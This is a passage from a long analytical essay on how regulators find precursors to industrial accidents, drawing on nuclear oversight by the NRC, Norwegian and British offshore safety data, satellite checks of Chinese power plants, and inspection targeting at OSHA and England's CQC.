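The independent checks were also fairly easy to make. In Gujarat, the engineering colleges measured the same chimneys with the same technology as the auditors. Latent faults in a reactor are harder to check, because no instrument can count them and a visiting inspector knows the plant less well than its engineers do. Staff may find many faults that inspectors overlook. These experiments could not have shown whether staff do, because each Norwegian firm got only one kind of audit in a given year, and the researchers in Gujarat treated the re-check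 as the truth.

The Norwegian experiment would be difficult to repeat on precursors because precursors are rare. With violation rates of 30 and 54 percent, a researcher needs about 60 audits of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If violations were ten times rarer, the researcher would need about 1,100 of each, and if they were a hundred times rarer, about 11,000. A nuclear regulator could run the experiment on common failures, such as misrecorded equipment tests, but it doesn't have enough reactors to run it on serious precursors.

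Still, some of the conclusions probably hold for hazardous industries. The best supported is that auditors report differently when the company they audit chooses and pays them. The same audit firms reported differently under the two arrangements at the same time, and the reason is not specific to pollution or to India. Duflo and colleagues cite a similar result from a study of American credit ratings, which compared an agency paid by the companies it rates with an agency paid by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the agency paid by companies had more business at stake. That study suggests that even a well-known auditor's concern for its reputation may not be enough to keep its reports accurate.

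A clean self-report probably means little unless someone independently checks a random sample. The importers, the plant-paid auditors and the banks all reported fewer problems than independent checks found. OSHA's survey, which had both random audits and large fines, was much more accurate.

The evidence on prevention is the least likely to apply in other settings. A drop in injuries at a factory is weak evidence that the risk of an explosion has fallen, as BP's record at Texas City showed. Telle also notes that Feinstein detected no improvement in compliance after safety inspections at American nuclear plants. Feinstein's study was not an experiment, but it is the only evidence here from an industry where the main worry is a rare catastrophe.

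## Who finds the precursors at American nuclear plants

Feinstein's study covered inspections from the 1980s, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has since built a much fuller record. Since 2000 it has rated every American reactor on both indicators the company reports and its own inspectors' findings. A separate program scores the worst failures by how close they brought a plant to an accident. For recent precursors, anyone can look up whether the company filed an event report and whether the NRC recorded a serious finding, but it is harder to learn who noticed the fault first.

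### How the NRC rates a plant

The NRC's rating system, the Reactor Oversight Process, covers seven areas of performance, such as preventing the events that start accidents, keeping emergency equipment ready, and protecting workers from radiation. Companies report performance indicators, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns, and inspectors contribute findings.

Each indicator and finding gets a color. A Green finding has very low safety significance, a White low, a Yellow substantial and a Red high. Some findings affect the risk of core damage, meaning that the fuel overheats and begins to fail. Among these, a White finding adds between one in a million and one in 100,000 to the yearly chance of core damage, a Yellow up to one in 10,000, and a Red more.

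The NRC uses the colors to decide how closely to watch a plant, following a table called the Action Matrix. A plant with only Green results stays in the first column and gets the baseline inspections that every plant gets. A plant with one or two White results moves to the second column and gets an extra inspection. A plant in the last column may not operate. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*, 90 of the 95 reactors were in the first column for 2025 and the other five were in the second.

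Resident inspectors also see information that is never included in the ratings. Each plant has a corrective action program that logs the problems its staff have found and what they plan to do about them. The inspectors routinely review this log, so they can learn about a failed part without an event report.

### How the NRC scores a precursor

The Accident Sequence Precursor program grew out of a 1978 review that urged the NRC to learn more from operating experience, and the inquiry into the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. Its analysts use a computer model of each plant to estimate the chance that different combinations of failures would damage the core. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes two kinds of score.

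The first is for a fault in equipment that nobody has yet needed. In simple form, the score is the increase in the yearly frequency of core damage multiplied by the fraction of a year that the fault lasted. Suppose a dead generator adds 2×10⁻⁵ a year, or two in 100,000, and stays dead for 162 days:

2×10⁻⁵ × 162/365 ≈ 9×10⁻⁶

The threshold for a precursor is 10⁻⁶, so this fault is about nine times the threshold. The 162 days comes from a real generator failure at the Summer plant in South Carolina in 2022, but the increase in risk is invented.

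A fault's duration matters as much as its severity. The generator in the example would cross the threshold after about 18 days. A fault that a monthly test could reveal would last about 15 days on average, and the generator would then score 8×10⁻⁷, which is too low to count. A plant that finds its faults quickly will therefore have fewer precursors, even if its equipment breaks just as often.

The second kind of score is for an event that has already begun, such as a sudden shutdown or the loss of the grid. Analysts calculate the chance that the event would have gone on to damage the core. Many plants have a higher threshold for this kind of score, to keep routine shutdowns off the list of precursors. In March 2024 a transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana shut down the reactor and cut off part of its outside power. The event scored 6×10⁻⁶, below Waterford's threshold of 1.8×10⁻⁵,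 so it was not a precursor, although an unnoticed generator failure with the same score would have been.

To find possible precursors, staff at Idaho National Laboratory read the 100 to 200 event reports that companies file each year and drop about 85 percent of them. NRC analysts study the rest and reject most of those. One rejected report, from the FitzPatrick plant in New York in 2023, concerned a procedure with the wrong fuel table, which had sometimes left a generator with six days of fuel instead of the required seven.

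The program also reviews inspection findings more serious than Green, with or without an event report. The NRC assesses the risk of each such finding, and since 2006 the analysts have generally reused that assessment as the score. They do their own analysis if other equipment was out of service at the same time, because a finding covers one deficiency and two overlapping faults can be much worse than either alone. The program can miss a fault that produces neither an event report nor a serious finding.

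### Precursors in 2023 and 2024

The main source of precursors shifted from government inspection in 2023 to company reporting in 2024. *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2023 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2024) listed five precursors, all from serious inspection findings. The companies had filed an event report for only one of them. The 2024 report (Hunter, 2025) listed ten precursors, nine of which had event reports.

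| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Event reports reviewed | 138 | 165 |
| Precursors | 5 | 10 |
| Precursors with an event report | 1 | 9 |
| Precursors without one | 4 | 1 |
| Scored through a serious finding | 5 at first, 3 after review | 8 |
| Scored by the program's own analysis | 0 at first, 2 after review | 2 |

A regulator that relied on event reports alone would have missed a third of the precursors over the two years, and four out of five in 2023. The companies did not necessarily break the reporting rule. All five unreported precursors involved the failure of a single generator at a site with others, and the rule's exemption for single failures with a working backup probably covered at least some of them.

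The numbers are too small to support much more than that. A fault that affects two reactors also counts as two precursors. One generator failure at Sequoyah in Tennessee accounts for two of the five precursors in 2023, because both reactors there depended on the generator, and a generator failure at Susquehanna in Pennsylvania accounts for two of the ten in 2024.

The Sequoyah failure is also why the table has revised figures. The NRC first treated it as a serious finding, then concluded that the company's performance had not been deficient. The agency found a minor violation in the maintenance instructions but could not directly attribute the failure to it. The precursor analysts then did their own calculation and got 1×10⁻⁵ for one reactor and 5×10⁻⁶ for the other, so both stayed on the list.

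Inspection findings are a poor way to detect failures that are nobody's fault. There was no event report for the failure at Sequoyah, so it seems to have reached the analysts only because inspectors at first suspected that the company was at fault. If they had cleared the company straight away, a failure ten times over the threshold might never have received a score.

Hunter counted 74 precursors over the ten years to 2024, 51 percent of them scored through findings. That share was 69 percent for the decade to 2016 and, by the NRC's count, 62 percent for the decade to 2018.

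### Who noticed the fault

The 51 percent is the share of precursors whose score came from the assessment of a finding. It does not mean that inspectors discovered half of all precursors, because the company may well have discovered the fault itself.

A pump failure at the Cooper plant in Nebraska, though too minor to be a precursor, shows how the company and the NRC divide the work. In August 2022, about six hours after operators started the pump, a bearing overheated and set off an alarm. The company's staff found oil leaks and later worked out that somebody had overtightened a nut when replacing the pump a month earlier. NRC inspectors then found that the work instructions had left out the manufacturer's directions for installing the bearing. They concluded that the company should have prevented the failure and recorded a Green finding.

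Several of the precursors in 2023 and 2024 look similar. A generator at Waterford broke down during a 24-hour test, and one at North Anna in Virginia failed during a scheduled test. The problem with the generator at Calvert Cliffs became apparent when it tripped, and South Texas's loss of its connection to the grid was obvious without an inspection. From descriptions like these, I would guess that inspectors were the first to notice only a small minority of the faults, but Hunter's lists don't record who noticed each one.

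Even when the company's own test revealed the failure, inspectors asked how long the equipment had been broken, why, and whether the same cause could disable other equipment, and the NRC quantified the risk. The five precursors without event reports entered the public record through this process. Hunter found that such findings usually resulted from inadequate procedures and ineffective corrective action programs, problems a company may be slow to recognize in itself.

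Both channels were slow, however. Thirteen of the 15 precursors in the two years were equipment faults, and the shortest lasted 92 days. Neither the company's routine tests nor the resident inspectors caught them sooner. The durations are long partly because shorter faults often score too low to make the list. Routine tests may also miss some faults, such as a leak that disables a generator only after many hours of running.

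### What happened when inspectors stayed away

The pandemic provides a rough test of what inspectors contribute. Minor findings by inspectors reached their lowest point in 2020, when the agency cut back inspections, while findings of problems that became apparent without anyone looking for them changed much less. If the plants had improved that year, both kinds should have fallen together. More likely, the problems were still there and nobody was recording them as findings.

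The test is rough because training on which problems to record had already lowered the count before the pandemic. The NRC staff say the effect of this training fades as inspectors leave, so some of the later rise may have happened anyway. The missing findings were also minor, and the companies may have found and fixed some of the same problems without telling anyone.

There was no similar dip in precursors. *Transmittal of the Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2020 Annual Report* (Thaggard, 2021) reports seven, close to the ten-year average of 7.4, and five of them came from the program's own analyses. That fits the idea that serious faults are mostly discovered when equipment fails, while minor ones are found when someone looks for them. But chance alone typically moves a count this small by two or three a year, so a few missed precursors would not have been noticeable.

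### The hole in the lid at Davis-Besse

As of 2018, the last precursor the NRC classed as "significant", meaning it scored 10⁻³ or more, was at Davis-Besse in Ohio in 2002. Both the company and the regulator had signs of the problem for years.

The water that cools this type of reactor contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. If the water leaks and evaporates, it can leave behind concentrated acid that corrodes ordinary steel. The lid of the reactor vessel was ordinary steel, more than six inches thick, with a thin stainless steel lining underneath. The control rods passed through the lid in metal tubes called nozzles, one of which cracked and leaked.

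Acid deposits built up on the lid, and by the refueling shutdown in April 2000 they were the color of rust. Workers did not remove all of them. The radiation monitors' filters normally lasted weeks, but they clogged with rust and at times needed changing every day or two. Staff also had to keep cleaning acid off the air coolers. Joints above the lid had leaked before, so staff had an innocent explanation. The company had repeatedly put off cutting larger openings in the structure around the lid, which would have made the lid easier to inspect and clean.

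Davis-Besse's indicators gave no warning. Its unexplained leakage stayed well under the limit of one gallon a minute, and the NRC regarded the plant as a good performer. A resident inspector had access to the company's report on the rusty deposits in 2000, but the agency did not follow up on it.

In 2001 another plant, Oconee in South Carolina, found a dangerous kind of crack in its nozzles. The NRC asked similar plants to check theirs, and its staff drafted an order that would have shut Davis-Besse by the end of the year. The company, FirstEnergy, argued for more time and gave the agency false information about its earlier inspections of the lid. The NRC let the reactor run until February 2002. The agency's inspector general later concluded that concern about the cost to FirstEnergy had strongly influenced this decision.

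In March 2002, workers repairing a cracked nozzle noticed that it was loose. They found a hole next to it, about the size of a pineapple, that went all the way through the steel. Less than half an inch of lining was holding back water at more than 2,000 pounds per square inch. If the lining had burst, the emergency cooling system should have replaced the lost water, but the NRC learned that debris might have blocked that system. The precursor program estimated the chance of core damage from the combined faults at about 6×10⁻³, or roughly one in 170.

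Credit for the discovery is hard to assign. FirstEnergy's workers found the hole in the steel, but only because the NRC had demanded an inspection for cracks, which the company had tried to postpone. The NRC eventually issued a Red finding and a $5.45 million fine, and FirstEnergy paid $28 million to settle a criminal case. The reactor stayed shut for two years.

More visits of the same kind might not have helped, because inspectors could not reach the lid while the reactor ran, and those on site already had several of the clues. They needed somebody to connect the filters, the coolers and the photographs of rust, and to insist on seeing the lid's bare metal. The Government Accountability Office concluded in 2004 that the NRC should have caught the corrosion, and that its inspections and assessments had given it inaccurate information about the plant's condition.

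### The cuts of 2026

A 2024 law, the ADVANCE Act, and a 2025 executive order directed the NRC to make its oversight more efficient and less burdensome. In response, NRC staff planned to cut inspection hours by 38 percent. The figures below are hours per year at a typical two-reactor site.

| Area | Before | Staff proposal | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 | −30% |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 | −56% |
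| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 | −38% |
| Security | 287 | 149 | −48% |
| Problem-solving, indicators and event follow-up | 327 | 165 | −50% |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 | −38% |

In March 2026, the five commissioners who head the agency approved most of the plan but changed two parts of it (Herrera, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). They kept a team inspection of each plant's corrective action program, which the staff had wanted to drop, but made it smaller and moved it from every two years to every three. They also scheduled the new 175-hour engineering inspection for every three years instead of annually.

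Obadina and Siwy's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes* estimates that the first change would add 35 hours a year and the second would cut about 117. The total would fall by about 42 percent, to roughly 1,160 hours. Engineering inspection would fall the most, from an average of 280 hours a year to about 58.

The argument for the cuts is that the plants have improved. *Commissioner Weaver's Comments on SECY-26-0014* cites declines in precursors, sudden shutdowns, serious findings and poor indicators, as well as the backup equipment added after the 2011 Fukushima accident. NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* adds that some inspections took a lot of time and found very little. For example, the corrective action procedure produced 972 findings in ten years. Only 12 were White, and none of those came from the team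 inspection.

*Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014* says this last argument misses the purpose of the team inspection, which is to judge whether a company's system for finding and fixing problems works at all. *Commissioner Wright's Comments on SECY-26-0014* supports keeping the inspection because inspectors from elsewhere bring a fresh perspective. This seems right after Davis-Besse, because the people who see rusty filters every week are the most likely to get used to them.

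The staff acknowledged disadvantages, including that inspectors might miss some latent problems without large teams and might be slower to identify the precursors of declining performance.

### Engineering inspections and self-assessment

The deepest disagreement is about engineering inspections, in which specialists check designs, calculations and maintenance for hidden errors. Marzano (2026), in *Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014*, argued that the number of serious findings is a bad measure of the inspections' value. The inspections are designed to catch equipment that is close to failing, so most findings are of very low significance. The benefit comes later, when an emergency pump works when it is needed. Marzano and Crowell both wanted the inspections to remain annual.

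The nuclear industry has previously proposed letting companies' own engineering assessments replace some NRC inspections. The 2026 changes do not do this, but Marzano observed that together they increase reliance on companies to find and correct their own deficiencies.

Self-assessment has advantages, since a company's engineers know the plant better than a visiting team and can spend longer on it. But a design error often survives because those engineers, or their predecessors, accepted the original calculation. Colleagues who check it may share the same assumptions, and they have less reason than a visiting team to write down an embarrassing answer.

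The NRC could test the idea fairly cheaply. A plant would assess a system and hand over its results, and an NRC team that had not seen them would then inspect the same system. Self-assessment could probably replace some inspections if the company's list of problems was nearly the same as the NRC team's or longer, but not if the team kept finding serious errors that the company had missed.

### Softer treatment of what companies find

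The NRC has also ended its separate procedure for verifying companies' indicators and moved parts of it into other inspections. Its staff said the checks had produced very few violations, few of which would have changed a plant's rating. The checks may have been unnecessary, or companies may have reported accurately because they expected to be checked. The federal workplace survey, which had random audits and large fines, was also accurate.

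The agency also raised the threshold for recording a finding. In general, a problem must now have had an actual effect, such as making a safety system inoperable. A problem that only might make equipment unreliable in future counts as minor. Companies must still correct minor violations, but fewer will appear in public inspection reports. The Midwest regional office, which oversees Davis-Besse, did not concur with the staff's paper.

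Under a separate decision in January 2026, a White finding that the company itself identified no longer counts in the Action Matrix, although inspectors still follow it up (Safford, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). Nieh (2025), in *Commissioner Nieh's comments on SECY-25-0045*, supported this as an incentive for companies to find and fix problems early, and Crowell agreed.

This is close to the policy that follows from Kaplow and Shavell's model, since companies lose less by coming forward. But it is hard to decide what the company "identified". If a generator breaks down in a scheduled test after months of neglect, the company ran the test but deserves little credit for vigilance. A generous definition could remove many of the recent generator failures from the ratings. The commissioners told the staff to define the term clearly.

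They also decided that several White results together would no longer put a plant in the third column, where oversight is much heavier. Crowell opposed this in *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-25-0045*. No plant had reached the third column that way since 2015. Crowell took this as a sign that the rule might be working, but it could equally mean that the rule was unnecessary.

### Whether falling counts justify fewer inspections

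The long decline in recorded precursors probably comes mostly from real improvement at the plants. If the plants had not improved, a 60 percent decline would have required the detection rate to drop by 60 percent, for example from 80 percent to 32 percent. Inspection hours fell by only 7 percent between 2000 and 2025, and the drop in sudden shutdowns also points to real improvement.

But the decline seems to have stopped. Hunter found a statistically significant fall in the rate of precursors over the decade to 2023, and no trend over the decade to 2024. Generator failures have become more common, with 16 such precursors in three years, which ties the record from 1990–1992. The staff justify the cuts with the 25-year comparison, which doesn't show that the decline may have stopped.

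The count also gives minor and severe precursors equal weight. Two losses of outside power made up about 65 percent of the total risk from the 74 precursors in the decade to 2024, and that total also shows no trend. A clean record at a single plant is not much of a guarantee either. South Texas had one precursor before 2024, in 1993, and then had three in a year.

Even a real and lasting improvement would not show that the plants need less inspection, because inspection may have helped cause it. Crowell called the staff's comparison of hours somewhat misleading, since baseline inspection had risen to nearly 2,400 hours per site between 2007 and 2012 before coming back down. Some of the improvement therefore happened while inspectors were doing more. Feinstein's results give some reason to doubt that inspections caused the improvement, but nobody has run an experiment that would settle the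 question.

The cuts will also make future counts harder to interpret. Suppose inspectors used to find 60 of every 100 faults and now find 40. If the number of faults rises from 100 to 120, the number found falls from 60 to 48, so a 20 percent increase in faults looks like a 20 percent decrease. The higher threshold for findings will lower the count further.

The staff plan to review the new program by December 2028, and the commissioners have said they could restore inspections if safety declines significantly. Crowell wanted the staff to say by the end of 2026 which measurements would count as evidence of harm. The commissioners' joint decision did not include that deadline, which would have made it harder to explain away bad results later.

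A better safeguard would be to keep the old hours and threshold at a dozen randomly chosen sites. Comparing them with the rest would show within a few years how many ordinary problems the lighter program misses. Precursors are too rare for the comparison to show the effect on them, since an average reactor has one only about every 13 years.

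## What regulators learn from data they collect themselves

With fewer inspectors on site, a regulator depends more on what it can learn from a distance. It can wait for companies to report their failures, or it can collect data on every site year-round by telling companies exactly what to count, demanding the raw records behind their totals, or running its own instruments. It can then check the data for anything unusual. Much of the data still comes from the companies, which can leave things out. But they no longer decide what counts as an incident, and the regulator can compare each company's figures with other companies' figures and with other evidence.

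### Counting near misses off Norway

Vinnem (2025), in *Risk Level project in Norwegian oil and gas*, recounts that in the late 1990s Norway's oil unions thought offshore safety was as bad as in the 1970s, while company managers said it "had never been better". The industry mainly tracked injury rates, which are a poor measure of major accident risk. The offshore regulator, now called the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority (Havtil), therefore started a program called RNNP to measure trends in risk. Vinnem, who helped design it, writes that both sides quickly accepted the first results in 2001.

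RNNP counts ten kinds of precursor on oil installations, which it calls near misses, including gas leaks, loss of control of a well, and ships on a collision course. Havtil's *Metoderapport Utviklingstrekk 2025 norsk sokkel*, the program's methods report, sets common definitions so that different companies count the same things. A leak from processing equipment counts if it releases at least 0.1 kilograms a second. A passing ship counts if it is heading into an installation's safety zone and nobody has contacted it by 25 minutes before it could hit. It also counts if a standby vessel had to go out to meet it. The limits are somewhat arbitrary, and Vinnem thinks the assumption that smaller leaks can't cause a major accident may need another look.

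The count also has to be divided by a measure of the work done, because more work usually means more incidents, and the choice of measure can determine whether the rate rises or falls. On mobile rigs, incidents involving lifting in the drilling area rose from 37 in 2024 to 50 in 2025, according to Havtil (2026). The rate rose from 6.6 to 8.1 per million hours worked but fell from 0.29 to 0.24 per well drilled, because the rigs drilled 63 percent more wells in only 9 percent more hours. The hourly rate better describes the danger to someone on shift, while the rate per well better describes the danger of drilling a well.

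Havtil checks the data against other sources. It recorded 208 injuries offshore in 2025, but never received the official injury form for 60 percent of them. Its staff learned of these while checking the quality of the data. A regulator that relied on the forms alone would have missed 12 of the year's 23 serious injuries. The companies may simply have neglected the paperwork, since the injuries evidently appeared in other records. The final count of serious injuries may well be nearly complete, and Vinnem considers underreporting of them unlikely because they are so severe.

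The companies' figures for outstanding repairs to surfaces, fireproofing and insulation were lower than Havtil's own audits of some operators had indicated.

Finally, the regulator needs a threshold for deciding when a change deserves an investigation. Havtil compares each year's rate with the range it would expect from the previous ten years. If the industry averaged 35 precursors a year, the count would usually vary between about 24 and 47 by chance alone. If the true average then rose by a quarter, the count would still fall within that range in about seven years out of ten.

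### Weighting near misses by the deaths they could cause

A simple count treats a small gas leak and a near-blowout as equal, a problem that also affects the American count of nuclear precursors. RNNP deals with it by giving each event a weight, which is the number of deaths that such an event would cause on average. Most events cause none, so the weights are small. Havtil took them mainly from risk analyses of 23 installations. For leaks on installations with a permanent crew, the average weights are:

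| Size of leak | Expected deaths per leak | Leaks in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 1 kg a second | 0.0022 | 5 |
| 1 to 10 kg a second | 0.0139 | 0 |
| More than 10 kg a second | 0.121 | 0 |

To get the overall score, Havtil multiplies the number of events of each kind by that kind's weight, adds the results and divides by the hours worked. The five leaks in 2025 contributed roughly 5 × 0.0022 = 0.011 expected deaths. A single large leak would have contributed 11 times as much. The score therefore varies widely from year to year, and Havtil also publishes a three-year average.

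The weights are rough estimates. For a large leak, the risk analyses gave from 0.018 to 0.163 expected deaths, depending on the installation and who did the analysis. In 2020 Havtil used newer analyses to cut the weight given to a ship on a collision course by 85 percent for most types of installation. It applied the new weights to every year back to 2000, so the revision did not create a false improvement.

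The standard weights also don't change when an installation's safety equipment gets worse, although a leak is more dangerous if the emergency valves are stuck. Havtil covers this separately by collecting equipment test results. In 2025 the emergency valves on pipes rising from the seabed failed an average of 1.6 percent of their tests, above the industry's own norm of 1 percent, while fire detectors failed 0.2 percent of theirs. An average installation tested its detectors 452 times but these valves 19 times, so one failed valve test would put it well over the norm. With so few tests, the valve figures are of little use for judging a single installation, though they are useful for the industry as a whole.

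### Asking the workers

RNNP also surveys offshore workers every two years. In late 2025, 6,349 answered, about a quarter of the workforce by Havtil's estimate. Contractors' employees were somewhat underrepresented, and Vinnem suspects that few temporary workers answer or get the chance to. The survey is still valuable because it can pick up problems that don't show up in the event data. One question is whether workers feel pressure not to report injuries or incidents that might "mess up the statistics". If more workers said yes while the number of incidents fell, Havtil would have good reason to doubt the fall. In 2025 the answers to this question improved.

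The event data also look good. Precursors peaked at 120 in 2002 and fell to below 40 a year by 2013. There were 32 in 2025, the same as in 2024, although Havtil gave the figure as 34 in its press release. The weighted score has also fallen over the long run. One event in 2025 was serious enough for Havtil to assess its weight individually. During a cutting operation, water mixed with gas shot up onto the drill floor, and the gas spread quickly to several parts of the installation.

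The maintenance data are more worrying. The backlog of preventive maintenance on fixed installations nearly doubled in 2025, to the highest level since 2015, although the backlog for safety-critical equipment fell somewhat. More than 40 percent of workers said that inadequate maintenance had made their workplace less safe. They rated this statement worse than any other about safety, though slightly better than in 2023. Both sources indicate a maintenance problem, and a regulator that looked only at precursors would have seen little sign of it. Havtil also noted in its annual report for 2025 that RNNP's results were generally good, but that it still found rule violations and worrying conditions through its own supervision.

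RNNP has been less successful at explaining its results. Precursors, leaks and serious injuries all stopped falling around 2013. Vinnem suspects that a fall in oil prices led operators to squeeze their suppliers and settle for "good enough" safety, but nobody has established that this was the cause. RNNP also keeps companies anonymous, so the public can't see which ones are doing badly. Even if it named them, there are too few precursors to score each company separately.

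### Britain's record of leaks

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) has collected data on offshore releases of oil and gas since 1992. Its *Offshore statistics* page also lists data on the equipment in use from 1992 to 2016, which researchers can use to calculate release rates for those years. The record is narrower than Norway's RNNP and uses different definitions. It covers releases that could kill or seriously injure someone, and HSE's *Quarterly Offshore Hydrocarbon Release Report* (2026) includes leaks of helicopter fuel as well as releases from wells and nearby pipelines. The annual totals for Britain and Norway therefore can't show which country is safer.

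Each British release is classed as minor, significant or major, under definitions that HSE (2025) agreed with the industry. Unlike Norway's weights, these classes do not show how many minor releases are as bad as one major release.

The British record also shows a conflict between speed and accuracy. HSE published its *Quarterly Offshore Hydrocarbon Release Report 2025* (2026) less than two months after the year ended, but it describes the figures as unofficial and has not validated them. HSE's official report for 2024, *Annual offshore statistics and regulatory activity report 2024* (2026), came out in April 2026, nearly 16 months after that year ended. A regulator looking for early signs of failure has to use the quicker figures and accept that some will be wrong.

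HSE used its inspections and investigations to learn what causes leaks, which a count of leaks does not show. In *Offshore process isolation failures present major accident hazard risk* (2025), it identified isolation failures as one of the main causes. These happen when workers do not properly seal off a section of equipment before opening it. HSE said its inspectors were still finding serious failings.

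### Checking chimneys from space

China requires polluters to measure their emissions automatically. From the end of 2013, more than 14,000 firms had to publish hourly readings from their chimneys online. Nobody has to fill in a form, but the companies still run the instruments.

In July 2014, China's sulfur dioxide limit for existing coal power plants fell from 400 milligrams per cubic meter of chimney gas to 200 in most areas, and to 50 in the most polluted and populous ones. Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018), in *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, compared the plants' readings with measurements from a NASA satellite. Because the satellite picks up pollution from every source in an area, they used 35 plants that each had at least half of the generating capacity within 35 kilometers.

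In areas with the milder limit, the plants' readings fell by 32.5 percent and the satellite's by 20.8 percent. In the strictest areas, the plants' readings fell by 51 percent, but the satellite's did not fall at all. (These figures are in log points, which approximate ordinary percentages of about 28, 19 and 40.) Some gap was to be expected because other sources kept polluting. When Karplus and colleagues included only plants with at least 70 percent of the local capacity, the two measures in the milder areas nearly matched, at about 27 percent each.

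Karplus and colleagues consider false readings a plausible explanation for the gap in the strictest areas. They found no sign that extra pollution from nearby factories had hidden a real improvement. They also found that plants in these areas often reported much better compliance after a few weeks of missing data. But a plant could have moved production to dirtier units without monitors, which would have produced the same gap without any false readings.

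The result for the strictest areas also comes from a small sample of 190 monthly observations, which implies only about seven plants. The satellite could have missed a modest improvement at these plants, but probably not one as large as they reported.

The plants in the strictest areas reported meeting the new limit only about half the time, so if the managers did falsify readings, they did not do so thoroughly. Still, they had an incentive to falsify, because the penalties for false data had historically been lower than those for exceeding the limit. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, violators report themselves only if they expect a larger penalty for concealing the violation.

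Satellite data can help inspectors choose which plants to visit, though it can't prove that a manager tampered with an instrument. The method works only for fairly isolated plants, and only 16 percent of the plants in the study had at least half of the local capacity. The failure must also be visible from outside, unlike the generator faults at American nuclear plants.

### Close calls near Washington

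On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Reagan National Airport near Washington. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The helicopter route passed close to the path airliners used to approach one of the runways.

Before the midair collision near Reagan National Airport in January 2025, the FAA already had data on how often helicopters and airliners came close to each other there. In March 2025, NTSB accident investigators counted 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when they were less than one nautical mile apart horizontally and less than 400 feet vertically. On 85 of these, they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

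The wider definition gives about 13 encounters a day, which staff could easily come to see as normal traffic, as NASA's engineers got used to foam strikes. The narrower one gives about two a month, which is much harder to dismiss. But neither figure could have led to an investigation unless somebody at the FAA had been responsible for looking at it.

The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) blamed the collision on failures in airspace design, safety oversight and risk management by the FAA and the Army. The probable causes it listed included the FAA's placement of the helicopter route and its failure to regularly review helicopter routes and "available data". It also found that air traffic control relied too heavily on pilots seeing and avoiding each other.

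The warning looks clearer in hindsight than it was at the time. The FAA had to watch many airports without knowing where an accident would happen, and a count from one airport means little without the counts from others. But the FAA had also received recommendations to reduce the risk of a collision at this airport, and the NTSB found that it had not acted on them. AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report* describes repeated warnings that the risk was growing. People had therefore recognized the precursor before the accident but had not been able to get the route changed.

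A regulator could guard against this by deciding in advance what it will do when a count reaches a threshold. For example, it could require a named official to review the route and publish a decision within 30 days if three encounters within the narrower distance occur in one month. The official might still decide wrongly, but would have to choose deliberately to ignore the data.

### Choosing where to inspect

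Data may also help a regulator decide where to send its inspectors. The workplace safety agency OSHA covers about 8 million American workplaces and, with state agencies, can visit fewer than 1 percent of them, according to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024). If data could identify the workplaces that most need a visit, the same number of inspections would do much more good.

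Johnson and colleagues estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a machine-learning model predicted that inspections would prevent the most. Simply inspecting the workplaces with the most predicted injuries would have done nearly as well. This is encouraging for other regulators, because they can predict injuries from past records alone, without the experiment needed to predict how many an inspection would prevent.

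These are calculations from past data, and OSHA did not try either rule. Employers might also change what they report once they learn that it is used in a model for choosing whom to inspect.

A similar idea worked badly in English hospitals. The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates more than 30,000 health and care providers in England, built a system called Intelligent Monitoring to help it decide which to inspect first. It combined many indicators into a risk score for each hospital trust (an organization that runs one or more public hospitals) and sorted the trusts into six bands.

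A system like this has to put very different indicators on one scale. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* proposes using the number of standard deviations between a hospital's result and the expected one. With many indicators, many warnings will occur by chance. If a regulator followed 100 indicators at each of 150 trusts and flagged every result more than two standard deviations worse than expected, it would get about 340 flags even if all the trusts were equally good.

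*Intelligent Monitoring* (Griffiths, Beaussier and colleagues, 2016) compared the risk scores of 103 trusts with the ratings that large teams of expert inspectors later gave them. The scores did not predict the ratings. If the CQC had treated the three riskiest bands as bad and the other three as good, it would have classified 49 of the 103 trusts correctly, slightly worse than chance.

The system did a little better at identifying the worst trusts. The riskiest band contained 6 of the 13 trusts that inspectors rated "Inadequate", along with 21 that they did not. A regulator that visited only this band would have missed 7 of the inadequate trusts. In this band, 22 percent of trusts were inadequate, compared with 9 percent of the rest. The band may have contained some information, but with so few inadequate trusts, chance could explain a difference of this size.

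The result does not prove that the indicators were worthless, because inspectors may have rated trusts inconsistently or looked at aspects of care that no indicator covered. A trust with a bad score may also have improved before the inspection. Even so, the CQC could not safely use the scores to decide which trusts to leave alone, and it later replaced the system. UKRI's *Using big data to detect failing hospitals* quotes the regulator as saying it had looked for the indicators most strongly related to its ratings.

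Targeting probably worked better for OSHA because it used past injuries to predict future ones, and injuries at these workplaces were common enough to measure. The CQC was trying to predict an expert judgment about a whole organization from a collection of indirect measures. A regulator trying to predict rare accidents is closer to the CQC's position because it has few accidents to learn from. It would have to train a model on inspection findings or common precursors and hope that these have the same causes as the rare accidents.

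### Why some inspections should stay random

Even a good model gets findings only from the sites inspectors visit. If it wrongly rates a group of plants as safe, inspectors will stay away, and there will be no findings to correct the error. The Center for Progressive Reform also points out that injury rates miss firms whose dangerous conditions have not yet seriously hurt anyone, which is where a regulator would hope to find early signs of failure.

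A small number of random visits can expose such a blind spot. Suppose a model implies that 2 percent of the low-risk sites have a serious fault. The regulator visits 40 of these sites at random and reviews the model if three or more have one. The chance of a review is about 5 percent if the model is right and about 95 percent if the true figure is 15 percent. This works only if the inspectors can recognize the fault.

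Random visits also keep some risk of discovery at the sites rated safe, which gives companies there a reason to report their own faults.

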